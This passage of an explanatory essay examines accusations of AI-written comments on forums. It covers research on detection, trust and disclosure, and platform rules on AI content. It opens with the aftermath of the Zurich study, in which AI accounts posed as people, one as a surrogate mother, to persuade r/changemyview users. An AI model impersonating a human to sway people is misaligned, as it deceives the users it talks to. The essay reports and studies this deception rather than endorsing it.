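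Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ..." and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. As a result, outsiders cannot check the draft's calculations.

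MacGregor believed the researchers had meant well, and said the apology and the promise not to publish were what he had most wanted. Most of the other moderators were less forgiving. The moderators still kept the researchers' names secret, and MacGregor removed a death threat from the discussion.

The university later distanced itself from the experiment. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, 2025). The draft, however, cites approval from the university's ethics committee. At the time of the article, the university was still investigating and Reddit's demands were unspecified. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because it was unclear whether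 to investigate the university or individuals.

MacGregor also wanted to know whether anyone would notify the users who had argued with the accounts. Someone who gave a delta to the supposed surrogate mother and missed the moderators' announcement may still believe they heard from a person who had been through surrogacy.

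## Accusations of AI use in comment threads

The rules of r/changemyview discourage users from saying in a thread that they suspect AI use. Users of many other forums say so freely, and researchers can study their public accusations. For *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (June 2026), Jason Miklian and John Katsos analysed 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They had a language model assess a sample of 7,500 apparent accusations of AI use and sorted 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the poster. "Confirmed" means only that the comment really was an accusation, whether or not the accuser was right.

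### The rise of "AI slop"

The share of accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both platforms, and "slop" came to account for 94% of those labels. To check whether commenters had simply become more suspicious of one another, Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fake sincerity, such as "shill" (someone paid to praise a product or cause) and "astroturf" (a campaign posing as a grassroots movement). They found no similar rise in these words. The accusations also shifted from mockery to gatekeeping, in which the accuser tells the poster that such writing has no place there, and to protests about AI's wider effects.

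The tenfold figure measures a share of accusations, not their number. If commenters made 1,000 accusations in one year, 20 of them with an insult, and 500 in a later year, 100 of them with an insult, the share would rise from 2% to 20% while the number of accusations halved. None of the study's headline results is a rate per comment, so they don't show how likely a poster is to face an accusation. The sample of 7,500 doesn't show this either, because the researchers chose its size. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports that accusations have grown along with the popularity of chatbots, which is very likely true, but it gives no count.

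Part of the rise may also reflect a change in vocabulary. "Slop" is a recent word for AI output, and someone who wrote "this reads like ChatGPT" in 2023 might write "AI slop" today without feeling any more hostile. The comparison with "shill" doesn't rule this out, since a new word for AI text wouldn't be expected to change how people use an old word for paid promoters. The evidence for a change in tone also comes from only 300 accusations. If these were spread evenly over four years, each year would have 75, and a share of 50% in any one year would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

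### Whether accusers pick out machine-written comments

Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that had not, using language markers that statistically distinguish AI text from human text. If accusers were good at spotting AI, the accused comments should have had more of these markers, but the markers did not predict which comments drew accusations. They conclude that the accusations serve as "social gatekeeping" and do not screen for AI.

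How much such a result can reveal depends partly on the number of comments compared. With 500 accused comments and 2,000 others, for example, the margin of error on a marker would be roughly

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/2,000) = 0.10 standard deviations

What the result implies about false accusations also depends on how well the markers work. Let a be the AI-written share of the accused comments, b the AI-written share of the others, and D the gap between AI and human comments on a marker, in standard deviations. The expected difference between the two groups is then

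(a − b) × D

Suppose D is 0.5 and researchers find no difference between groups of those sizes. With a margin of 0.10, a can exceed b by at most about 20 percentage points. If 2% of the other comments were AI-written, at most about 22% of the accused ones were, so about 78% or more of the accusations were false. But if D is only 0.1, perhaps because posters edited the chatbot's text or because the comments were short, the comparison might find no difference even if almost every accusation were correct.

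Nobody knows who wrote the accused comments, so the study can't give a rate of false accusations. But its findings make it hard to believe that accusers reliably spot the usual signs of chatbot prose. They might be reacting to something else, such as a poster who replies to everyone within a minute.

They may also be judging whether a comment fits its setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared survey answers from school and university students in Vermont with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. The students associated AI with a neutral tone and a lack of opinions, whereas the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group suspected writing that would be out of place in its own setting, which was conversation for the students and an encyclopedia for the editors. If Reddit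 communities differ in the same way, a marker that raises suspicion in one could lower it in another, and the two effects would cancel out in Miklian and Katsos's comparison.

The students also contradicted one another. Some said AI writing was flowery and others said it was plain, and they cited both mistakes and a lack of mistakes as signs of AI. With signs this varied, almost any comment could look suspicious to someone.

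Wikipedia editors placed 11,882 tags alleging AI use between October 2024 and September 2026, and three people placed 70% of those that Morgenstern and colleagues could trace to an editor. The stated reasons got shorter over the first nine months of 2026. In January and February, 63% to 78% of tags carried a reason of at least four words, compared with 20% to 26% in August and September. By then, many editors only linked to a noticeboard where volunteers coordinate the removal of AI text. The three most active editors began this habit, and others took it up about two months later. The link saves time for editors who know the noticeboard, but it usually identifies no feature of the text, so the page's author has nothing specific to answer.

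False accusations are easier to prove when evidence other than style settles who wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 36 reader reviews that accused books of AI authorship, and two of the accused books could not have contained text from a language model. The study suggests that the reviewers of those two books were using "AI-generated" as shorthand for formulaic writing. Seven of the 36 reviews offered no evidence, while four pointed to AI output still visible in the book, which is about the strongest evidence a reviewer could give. The two proven errors show that formulaic human prose can be enough to prompt an accusation, but they don't establish how often such accusations are wrong.

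Practice doesn't necessarily make people better at recognizing AI-generated content. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that judges whether media posts are real or AI-generated. Its members leaned towards calling real material AI, increasingly so over the year, although their overall accuracy held steady. They did better when definite evidence surfaced early. Individuals seldom mentioned where a post had come from, but this information appeared about four times as often in the community's summaries of its discussions. These findings may not apply to ordinary comment threads, because media posts differ from written arguments and members of r/RealOrAI are there to investigate, whereas an accuser in an ordinary thread has usually come to argue about something else.

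### How "bot" became an insult

The word "bot" went through a similar change on Twitter years before ChatGPT. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22.3 million English replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word. They trained a language model on 2,000 hand-labelled replies to recognise accusations, and it identified just over nine million, posted by 2.4 million accounts.

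Up to 2016, the words used most similarly to "bot" in these accusations included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". The accusations also became more toxic, although ordinary replies on Twitter did not. In the early years, people typically accused accounts that repeatedly posted the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with a stock sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest clusters of accused tweets were about political subjects, such as vaccination and the Trump-Biden contest.

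Assenmacher and colleagues then used Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is, to score 13,638 accounts that at least two people had called bots. Accounts accused before 2017 scored much higher than those accused later. The correlation between an account's score and its number of accusers fell from an already weak 0.23 to 0.08, so having many accusers was hardly better evidence that an account was a bot than having two.

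Botometer makes mistakes, and newer bots may be better at evading it, which would also lower the later scores. The team couldn't score deleted accounts, so bots that Twitter had removed are missing, and accusers may have been right more often than the scores suggest. Deletion doesn't easily explain the drop after 2016, though, because Twitter had more time to remove the older bots.

The study also used the accounts people followed to estimate the politics of accuser and accused in 2,670 American accusations. Most accusers leaned left and most of the accused leaned right. People on the left also accused one another fairly often, while people on the right rarely did. This may reflect prejudice against opponents, or it may reflect where people had heard that bots were active, since "russian" was among the words closest to "bot" from 2018. The data can't separate these explanations, and no comparable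 study shows whether accusations of AI use follow party lines.

People who call an account a "bot" usually mean that there is no person behind it, whereas people who accuse a commenter of using AI may accept that the commenter is real and dispute only that they wrote the comment. Rob, for example, is a real resident with a real opinion about the high street, but an accusation of AI use against him would still be true.

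### Expecting machines everywhere

People who overestimate how many accounts are run by machines will also overestimate how often their suspicions are right. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked 964 people what percentage of social media accounts were bots. The average guess was 31.9%. This is far higher than Twitter's own figure of 5% for false or spam accounts and an academic estimate of 9% to 15% for automated accounts in 2017, although those figures cover only Twitter and define bots differently.

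The participants then sorted 20 Twitter profiles into humans and bots without learning whether they were right, and their average guess rose to 37.8%. Half of those profiles were bot-like, so participants had some reason to raise their guess, and without a control group the researchers can't be sure that the task caused the rise. The average first guess, 31.9%, matters more here. In the earlier base-rate example, the reader's accusations would be right 14% of the time if 2% of comments were AI-written, but a reader who assumed a base rate of 31.9% would expect to be right 79% of the time.

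Participants also thought bots influenced other people more than themselves, with average ratings of 3.1 for others and 2.0 for themselves on a five-point scale. Someone who believes this has a motive to make accusations in public, because a warning seems more useful if other readers are more easily influenced.

The evidence that people see their opponents as bots is less consistent. Yan and colleagues mention the tendency, citing earlier experiments. Assenmacher and colleagues describe one of these in more detail. In it, Wischnewski and colleagues expected Twitter users to take accounts with opposing politics for bots more often. Participants as a whole did not, but the more experienced users did, and Wischnewski's team suspected that they were calling accounts bots to express disagreement. Assenmacher and colleagues also discuss a similar finding by Halperin, who studied 525 comments on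 Israeli politicians' Facebook posts before the 2019 elections and found that partisans used "bot" to belittle human right-wingers. People who use the word this way may not be mistaken about who is human, because they may not be making a factual claim.

### Three people who said they wrote it themselves

Jenny Campbell is deaf and came to depend on writing because she struggled to communicate as a child. She answered a question about mental health on Reddit. Her three paragraphs began and ended with an affirmation, as she had learned to do, and someone replied that AI had written them. WHYY found that she had defended herself against such accusations roughly a dozen times over five months, and that some of the accusations turned into harassment. She eventually stopped using em dashes and began putting mistakes into her comments, which she called "painful".

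A non-native English speaker in a Straight Dope forum thread, *Second time I've been accused of using AI to compose posts*, also gave up em dashes after learning to use them. Each human writer who abandons the dash makes the remaining ones more likely to come from machines, so people who keep using it look more suspicious.

A reviewer called a paper submitted by the scientist E. M. Wolkovich "obviously ChatGPT", and the editor vaguely agreed that the style was unusual. In her account on Dementia Researcher, Wolkovich explains that she writes in plain-text files and tracks them with Git, software that keeps a history of changes, so she could show how the text had developed. Hackaday's *AI’s Existence Is All It Takes To Be Accused Of Being One* (2024) discussed how readily people had accepted a charge of fraud made without evidence. People accused of using AI in comment threads usually lack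 evidence like Wolkovich's, because hardly anyone keeps a version history of a forum comment.

The third case ended better. In a Hacker News thread, *Have you been falsely accused of AI-generated content?*, an engineer described how a colleague made this accusation during a code review. The engineer objected, they talked about it, and now have clearer expectations about disclosing AI use. They had a reason to sort it out because they had to keep working together, whereas strangers in a comment thread can just leave.

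Apart from Wolkovich's files, these accounts rest on the word of the accused. *The Internet's New Favorite Insult* reports that when a follower complained that Olivia Dreizen Howell's Instagram post was obviously AI-generated, Howell replied that she had written it without a machine. Someone who had used a chatbot could say the same, so a denial gives readers very little evidence, even when it is true.

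### Ending an argument without answering it

Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students a short exchange about ghosting, the practice of cutting off contact without explanation. Person A says it is never acceptable. Person B replies that it isn't ideal but that some situations are more complicated. Person A answers, "this feels very chatgpt", without addressing B's point. Some students pointed to features of B's text, such as its dashes, while others took the remark as a dismissal of B's position or behaviour.

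If Rob answers Ines's question about the towns by saying that her reply reads like ChatGPT, she has to defend her honesty, which she has no good way to do, and he no longer has to name the towns. Some of the two hundred readers may stop reading her comments. Her question would be just as good if a chatbot had written it, because a request for a source doesn't rely on trust in the writer.

An accusation against Rob would be more relevant, since readers have to take his word for his claim about shopper numbers. It still wouldn't show that the claim is false, and Rob could make the same accusation in return. In one large cluster of accused tweets on Twitter in 2021, people were calling each other bots.

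Even so, readers have a good reason to act on suspicion. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop* asks why anyone should bother to read what nobody bothered to write, and complains that working out whether something is AI-generated takes effort in itself. A reader defending their own time doesn't need to be certain, or even to think AI use more likely than not. Suppose Ines would value a real exchange with Rob at 40 minutes of her time and an exchange with his chatbot at nothing, and that her reply takes 30 minutes to write. If p is the chance that a chatbot wrote his comment, replying is worthwhile only if

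(1 − p) × 40 > 30

which means p must be below 25%. If she puts the chance at 30%, she does better to walk away, although Rob more probably wrote the comment himself.

If Rob walks away when he sees a 30% chance that a poster is using AI, he loses one reply. If he made a public accusation on the same evidence, he would be wrong seven times in ten, and an innocent poster would suffer most of the harm. A public warning can be worth the risk when the evidence is strong, since it spares other readers the same detective work. Silence can also do harm, as the future r/changemyview moderator found when he recognised one of the Zurich accounts as a bot and told nobody.

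A private report to the moderators avoids both problems, though it gives these volunteers more work. Gilbert, who moderates the history forum r/AskHistorians, describes keeping communities human as a job "as grueling as it is fraught". Ines could also make no accusation and wait for Rob to name the towns before she writes any more.

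## What suspicion and disclosure do to trust

Even if Ines never accuses Rob in public, her suspicion may lower her opinion of him and make her warier of neighbours who wrote every word themselves. Researchers began studying how suspected AI use affects trust before ChatGPT existed, but their early work was on holiday lets rather than debates.

### Distrust where people and machines mix

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked American adults to imagine booking a room through a site like Airbnb and to rate their trust in each host from 0 to 100. In the first of three experiments, people had written every profile, but one group believed that the hosts had written their own and the other believed that an AI system had written them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average of 66.64.

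In the second experiment, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. They rated each profile on a six-step scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", and the more they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. Hosts whose profiles had earned high trust in earlier research lost about 2.5 points of trust with each step toward AI, while those who had earned little lost only 0.8. However, participants may have suspected AI because they disliked a profile.

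The third experiment reduced this problem by choosing the profiles in advance. A separate group had picked 15 that looked AI-written and 15 that looked human-written, and new participants rated some of each. The averages below follow from the published regression.

| What participants believed | AI-looking profiles | Human-looking profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 71.1 | 69.3 |
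| AI wrote some, with no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| AI wrote some, and labels showed which | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| AI wrote some, and participants had to guess which | 66.2 | 69.4 |

Jakesch and colleagues named this distrust in mixed sets the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Without labels, the AI-looking profiles lost less than a point. Most of the gap came from higher ratings for the human-looking profiles, and that increase could be due to chance. The AI-looking profiles lost about five points when participants had to judge who wrote each profile before rating the host. Suspicion may therefore harm trust mainly when something prompts readers to look for AI, such as an accusation in a thread.

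Participants rarely questioned the accuracy of the supposedly AI-written profiles. They complained that the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and some thought the hosts were lazy. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, also links the negative reaction more to the belief that someone has outsourced the effort than to AI itself. That resentment is more justified in a debate, where someone using AI may not have read the comment they are answering.

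### Suspected help and actual help

A later experiment came closer to an argument between strangers. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text message. Some participants, chosen at random, could use Google's "smart replies", short ready-made responses that made up about 14% of messages. Afterwards, participants estimated how often their partner had used smart replies.

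The more AI use participants suspected, the less cooperative and more domineering they found their partner, regardless of how much the partner had actually used it. Their suspicions were not very accurate. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

Actual use of smart replies had the opposite effect, making partners seem more cooperative and likeable, perhaps because the replies tend to be cheerful. The evidence for this effect is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned who could use the replies. They could not randomly assign suspicion, and someone may suspect a partner of using smart replies because the partner seems cold.

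If both results hold for pasted arguments, people gain from using AI unnoticed and lose from being suspected of using it, and the people who gain will often not be the ones who lose. Smart replies are only a few words long, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of Rob's three paragraphs. But in Röttger's experiments, readers who didn't know about the AI also trusted AI-assisted writers with more money.

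### Owning up and being caught

Rob could avoid deceiving anyone by adding a line about the chatbot, but people would probably trust him less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds, among others. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure makes work seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with how people think it should be done. Trust was lower whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and a general dislike of algorithms did not fully explain the difference.

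The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had checked its output. A non-native speaker who honestly discloses an AI grammar check may therefore lose some trust.

Being exposed by someone else damaged trust more than admitting to AI use did. Schilke called exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Rob would therefore keep the most trust by successfully hiding his use of the chatbot, less by admitting it, and the least if Ines proved it. Outside an experiment, she would rarely have proof, and he could deny it.

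An AI label seems to lower readers' opinion of the writer more than their opinion of the text. In most of the persuasion experiments, the label made little difference to how far a message changed people's minds. *LLM or Human?* describes an earlier experiment by Rae in which people trusted a text equally with and without an AI label, but considered its creator less qualified and less hard-working when it had one. If Rob disclosed that he used the chatbot, his comment might persuade just as many readers and still lower his standing in the town.

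### Experts who trusted more when told

*LLM or Human?* reports the opposite of a disclosure penalty. In this January 2026 study, 69 readers with expertise in machine learning rated the abstracts of research papers. Each abstract was either the original, a language model's rewrite of the original, or written entirely by the model. The researchers told about half the readers which kind they were reading and asked the others to guess.

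| Abstract | Average trust when guessing (−2 to 2) | Average trust when told |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-generated | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The readers' written comments suggest why. Those who had to guess the source acted as "authenticity detectives", looking for robotic phrasing or for mistakes a non-native speaker might make. Those who knew the source acted as "quality assessors" and complained, for example, that an abstract gave no numbers. On the town forum, an honest label might likewise let Ines focus on whether trade in those other towns recovered.

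But these figures don't show that disclosure raised trust. The researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether readers who knew the source differed from those who guessed. For the AI-generated abstracts, the kind most like Rob's comment, the gain was only 0.03. The larger gains were for abstracts that a person had at least drafted, so readers may just have been glad to learn that a person was involved.

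The guessing task may also have lowered trust among the uninformed readers in this study, since Jakesch's participants trusted AI-looking profiles least when they had to guess who wrote them. Uninformed readers who were not asked to guess might have trusted the abstracts as much as those who knew the source. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites this study as showing that disclosure ends suspicion and increases trust, which is a firmer conclusion than the figures support.

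The participants were also unusual. All of them had used language models, and 39% belonged to a group that welcomed AI in research but strongly favoured disclosure. Their field increasingly treats disclosure as a professional duty, so they may have seen it as a sign of integrity. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment that showed news readers AI disclosures with varying levels of detail, also found that only some disclosures lowered trust.

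The penalty may depend on what readers regard as normal. It disappeared among Jakesch's participants when they thought every host had used AI. Schilke and Reimann suggest in The Conversation (2025) that it could be smaller in workplaces where people accept AI use as legitimate. A forum whose members mostly dislike chatbots is very different from such a workplace, so their 13 experiments are probably the better guide to what would happen to Rob.

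### Doubt about comments that people wrote themselves

Hidden AI use may also harm people who never use AI. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool into an imitation of Reddit and had 15 people use it to answer real posts from mental health forums. The tool could draft a reply or suggest changes to one. Participants rated the resulting replies highly, and some said the tool made them more willing to respond.

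They also worried about what would happen if everyone had the AI tool. One thought that merely knowing the tool existed would make posters doubt whether a person had written any given comment. Another imagined a poster asking, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?", and concluding that nobody had read their post. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover, and it would occur even if every AI-assisted reply were kind and accurate.

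Fifteen people predicted this effect, but the study did not observe it. The setting also matters. Much of the value of a reply to someone in distress comes from another person having taken the trouble to write it. That matters less in an argument about a high street, although Ines would still want to know whether Rob had read her argument.

Other experiments show that suspicion of AI can hurt human writers, but they don't show a general loss of trust. People had written all the host profiles in Jakesch's study, so any distrust of "AI" profiles was distrust of human work. But participants who thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing trusted the human-looking ones no less than participants who thought hosts had written them all. In the study of research abstracts, readers who had to guess thought AI had written or edited 18 of 32 human-written abstracts, all of which predated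 ChatGPT. Random guessing would have given about 21, because two of the three possible answers involved AI, so the result doesn't show widespread doubt.

The freelance market offers better evidence of spillover, since workers on Freelancer.com who still tailored their own cover letters also lost credit.

On a forum, suspicion would probably do the most harm to people whose natural style matches other readers' idea of a chatbot's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes a professor who was falsely accused over their emails and said that such accusations are common among autistic people. It also describes an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" writing had led her own professor to accuse her. These are individual reports, so they can't show how much more often autistic writers face suspicion.

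Suspicion also seems to depend on the subject. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that 13 of 37 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers about generative AI, or 35%, suggested that AI had written the book. In the other seven categories combined, the figure was about 3%, though suspicion appeared in all of them and reached 5.7% for gardening books. Reading about AI may lead readers to suspect its use, or books about AI may contain more machine-written text. The study couldn't separate these explanations, but either could make people more suspicious in a thread about chatbots than in one about parking.

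The reviews don't show how many readers had doubts, because the study collected the most visible complaints. Half of the critical reviews of the book that drew the most suspicion mentioned AI authorship, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars. A writer can therefore remain popular even when some reviewers suspect them of using AI.

### Why hiding can pay

Readers say they want to know about AI use. Participants in the health-advice experiment by Shulman and colleagues, for example, wanted transparency about AI-written advice. But if readers punish posters who disclose AI use, a poster who cares only about reputation will weigh the damage from disclosing against the risk of being exposed.

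Let d be the trust that a poster loses by disclosing, e the trust they lose if someone exposes them, and q the chance of exposure. Hiding costs less on average when

q × e < d

Suppose a commenter who discloses AI use loses 10 points of trust, one who is caught hiding it loses 30, and readers catch one hidden case in 20. A commenter who hides AI use then loses an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, compared with 10 for one who discloses it. Disclosure would lose less trust only if the chance of being caught rose above one in three, the loss from being caught exceeded 200 points, or the loss from disclosure fell below 1.5 points.

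People who post often are more likely to be exposed. If each hidden comment has an independent 5% chance of exposure, someone who posts eight has a 34% chance of being exposed at least once, with an average loss of just over 10 points. After 30 comments, the chance is 79% and the average loss is about 24 points. If a frequent poster can disclose once and lose only 10 points in total, disclosure is the better choice from the eighth comment on.

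Newcomers and people with throwaway accounts therefore have the strongest incentive to hide their AI use, and they may also have little trust to lose. For regulars, the calculation probably overstates the risk of being caught, because readers who miss someone's chatbot prose once may well keep missing it.

False accusations make hiding AI use even more attractive. If readers also believe accusations against 4% of human-written comments, people who write their own lose an average of 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. People who secretly paste AI text then lose only 0.3 points more on average, and they save the effort of writing. Fear of exposure discourages AI use only if readers can tell AI-written comments from human-written ones, and the study of accusations on Hacker News and Reddit gives little sign that they can.

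*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) reports He and Bu's finding that about 70% of the academic journals they analysed had policies on language models, but only about 0.1% of the papers they examined from 2023 onwards explicitly disclosed using one. Statistical signs in the text suggested that far more authors had done so.

People may stay silent for reasons other than fear of a penalty. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some say nothing because they consider their AI use appropriate or normal. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of a form that helps authors write disclosure statements, often saw disclosure as an honour system that nobody checks. Several preferred to describe their AI use vaguely because of how readers might take it. Forum posters have less to lose than researchers,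 but usually no editor asks them for a statement.

### Whether people write differently, or leave

There is little direct evidence that suspicion changes how people write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Their sentence lengths and use of pronouns and contractions were much like those of the other nine, and most people in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost unchanged. A few warned writers chose not to use the chatbot, and Tabach says nobody in the other group made that choice.

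Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The figure fell to 52% without one warned writer, who had written both pieces unaided. Tabach's statistical test treated the 1,999 judgments as independent, but they covered only 41 texts, so the difference could easily reflect which writers happened to be in each group.

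The warning also carried no penalty, and it was tested on people who had a chatbot at hand. For people who write their own comments and fear a false accusation, the evidence is mainly personal accounts, such as those of the deaf Reddit user and the non-native speaker who gave up em dashes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts removed 23% of the 254 em dashes, but their task was to make the drafts sound like themselves, not to avoid suspicion.

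Morgenstern and colleagues argue that when people call writing AI-generated, they also help set the limits of what counts as acceptable human language. If they are right, careful writers might drop good words because readers associate them with chatbots. The study did not measure whether writers do this.

Evidence that suspicion drives people away is weaker still. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. But programmers who can get answers from a chatbot have less reason to ask strangers, and the site was also in dispute with its users over its AI policies and a deal with OpenAI. Earlier research the paper cites found that more sociable Reddit communities held up better. If distrust of AI text were the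 main cause, one might expect those communities to suffer at least as much, since people go there for human company.

Researchers could learn more by measuring how much people post before and after someone publicly accuses them of using AI, and comparing the change with that of similar people who were never accused. This method would still miss people who say nothing and read less, or who decide that the next reply isn't worth the time.

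## Rules on AI-written comments and how they are enforced

Rob's comment would break the rules on some sites but not on others, and many sites have no rule that clearly applies to it. *AI Rules?* (2024), a survey by Lloyd and colleagues of Reddit communities with written rules, found that almost 19% of the largest 1% had a rule about AI. Smaller communities were much less likely to have one. These rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, where the worry may be more about pictures than arguments.

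Platform companies also have few published rules that would cover Rob. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues searched the policies, help pages and announcements of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Of the 40, 27 explained how they govern AI-generated content. Of these, 25 applied their existing rules to it, such as bans on impersonation, and 18 asked users for labels or added labels themselves. Only five restricted AI content that broke no other rule. Nine platforms defined the term, and TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio but not text. Rob impersonated nobody, so most of these rules would not apply to his comment. The study covers what companies publish, which may differ from what they do, and some have probably changed their rules since.

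### Bans

The Hacker News guidelines now include the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments", which AIToolly (2026) dates to 11 March 2026. The moderator dang had earlier said that the site had never allowed generated comments, even long before ChatGPT, but was reluctant to write this down, partly because it arguably followed from the existing guidelines and partly because users were coping well. The written rule also covers AI-edited comments, which are harder to recognise by their style than generated ones.

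Users are not supposed to enforce the ban in public. Under the same guidelines, they should not insinuate that others are shills, foreign agents "and the like", because such claims are "usually mistaken". Worried users can instead email the moderators, who will look at the data. This should protect people from false accusations, and moderators can probably see records of an account's behaviour that readers can't. But Miklian and Katsos still found public accusations of AI use on Hacker News. Some users may not know the guideline, or may not think it covers AI.

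Stack Overflow banned AI answers in 2022. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* lists the reasons given in the site's help document: users expect people to have written the answers, AI can't reliably cite sources, and anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could already have asked for one. The last reason applies equally to AI text pasted into a debate, whether or not it is labelled, since Ines could have asked a chatbot herself for arguments in favor of the closure.

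The ban has also affected people who say they didn't break it. Pang and colleagues note complaints from users on several platforms that moderators wrongly deleted their answers, and cite one from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. These complaints don't prove that the deletions were wrong. Pang and colleagues also attribute a 2023 moderators' strike to the network's ambiguous AI policies.

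Wikipedia has separate rules for articles and for the talk pages where editors argue about them. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, it barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles. Its earlier rule barred only articles generated from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

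The rules for Wikipedia's talk pages are less clear. Wikipedia's page on large language models says that using them to write comments "in a non-transparent way" is "strongly discouraged", and allows editors to hide obviously generated comments. But *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post by Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new editors, describes AI in talk page discussions as prohibited. A newcomer who read both would not know whether AI-written comments are banned or only discouraged.

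Hiding only obvious cases leads to few false accusations, and hiding a comment harms its author less than a ban would. However, this approach mostly catches careless people. Rob cut the chatbot's opening pleasantry, which may have been enough to avoid detection.

Bans place the greatest burden on people who obey them. A non-native speaker who follows the Hacker News rule strictly can't even use a grammar check, while someone who breaks it undetected loses nothing. Rules against AI can also exclude people for other reasons. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that a Reddit community for open-source software banned AI projects in October and added rules that exclude solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

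### Duties to disclose

The moderators of r/changemyview forbid undisclosed AI content, but this rule does not bar posters from using AI if they disclose it. At The Motte, another debate forum, several users caused controversy by posting AI content, and the moderators agreed that such content should be labeled. They decided not to punish those users, who had broken no rule and had been open about using AI. The moderators disagreed about whether people should quote a chatbot like any other speaker or only link to its answer. One member complained that most of the discussion was about people using AI with little effort to win "slapfights on the internet", and asked how much effort would make it acceptable.

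The software project web-platform-tests, which maintains shared tests for the web, has a stricter version. Its *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* requires contributors to label any AI text in a discussion, so that readers aren't deceived about its source, and to put it in a collapsible section, so that it doesn't clutter the discussion. Contributors who repeatedly break the rules may lose the right to contribute.

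The EA Forum (2026) required disclosure of AI use in posts, but dropped the rule in July. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Some low-effort generated posts opened with a statement that the author had edited them substantially and endorsed them. One reader thought the forum's warning box had frightened people into declaring every use, and disliked reading past the declarations.

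The forum now runs each post through Pangram's detector and adds a label automatically. Its moderators had already used Pangram to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and called it "remarkably accurate". But they were judging from experience, and would rarely learn about AI text that the detector had missed. Writers can see the label while a post is still a draft, so an honest writer can dispute a mistake before publication, but others can keep changing words until the label disappears.

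None of this applies to replies. Tremlett and Francis explain that the forum doesn't label comments or short "quick takes" and only asks people to disclose AI use in them. Most arguing happens in comments, so readers there still depend on the poster's honesty.

A disclosure rule can even mislead readers when few people comply with it. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are AI-written, each by a different poster. If nine of the ten posters disclose this, only one of the 91 unlabelled comments is AI-written, so readers can reasonably assume that an unlabelled comment is human. If only one discloses it, nine of the 99 unlabelled comments are AI-written. An unlabelled comment is then hardly more likely to be human than before the rule, but readers who know about the rule may still assume that it is human. Compliance could well be this low, because posters who disclose usually lose trust and those who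 don't are seldom caught.

### Limits on how much the chatbot does

In its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, the forum told established users to vouch for everything they posted, leave out anything they hadn't verified, avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and spend at least one minute on every 50 words. The minimum for a 200-word comment is therefore four minutes, a tenth of the 40 minutes that Ines would need to check four factual claims.

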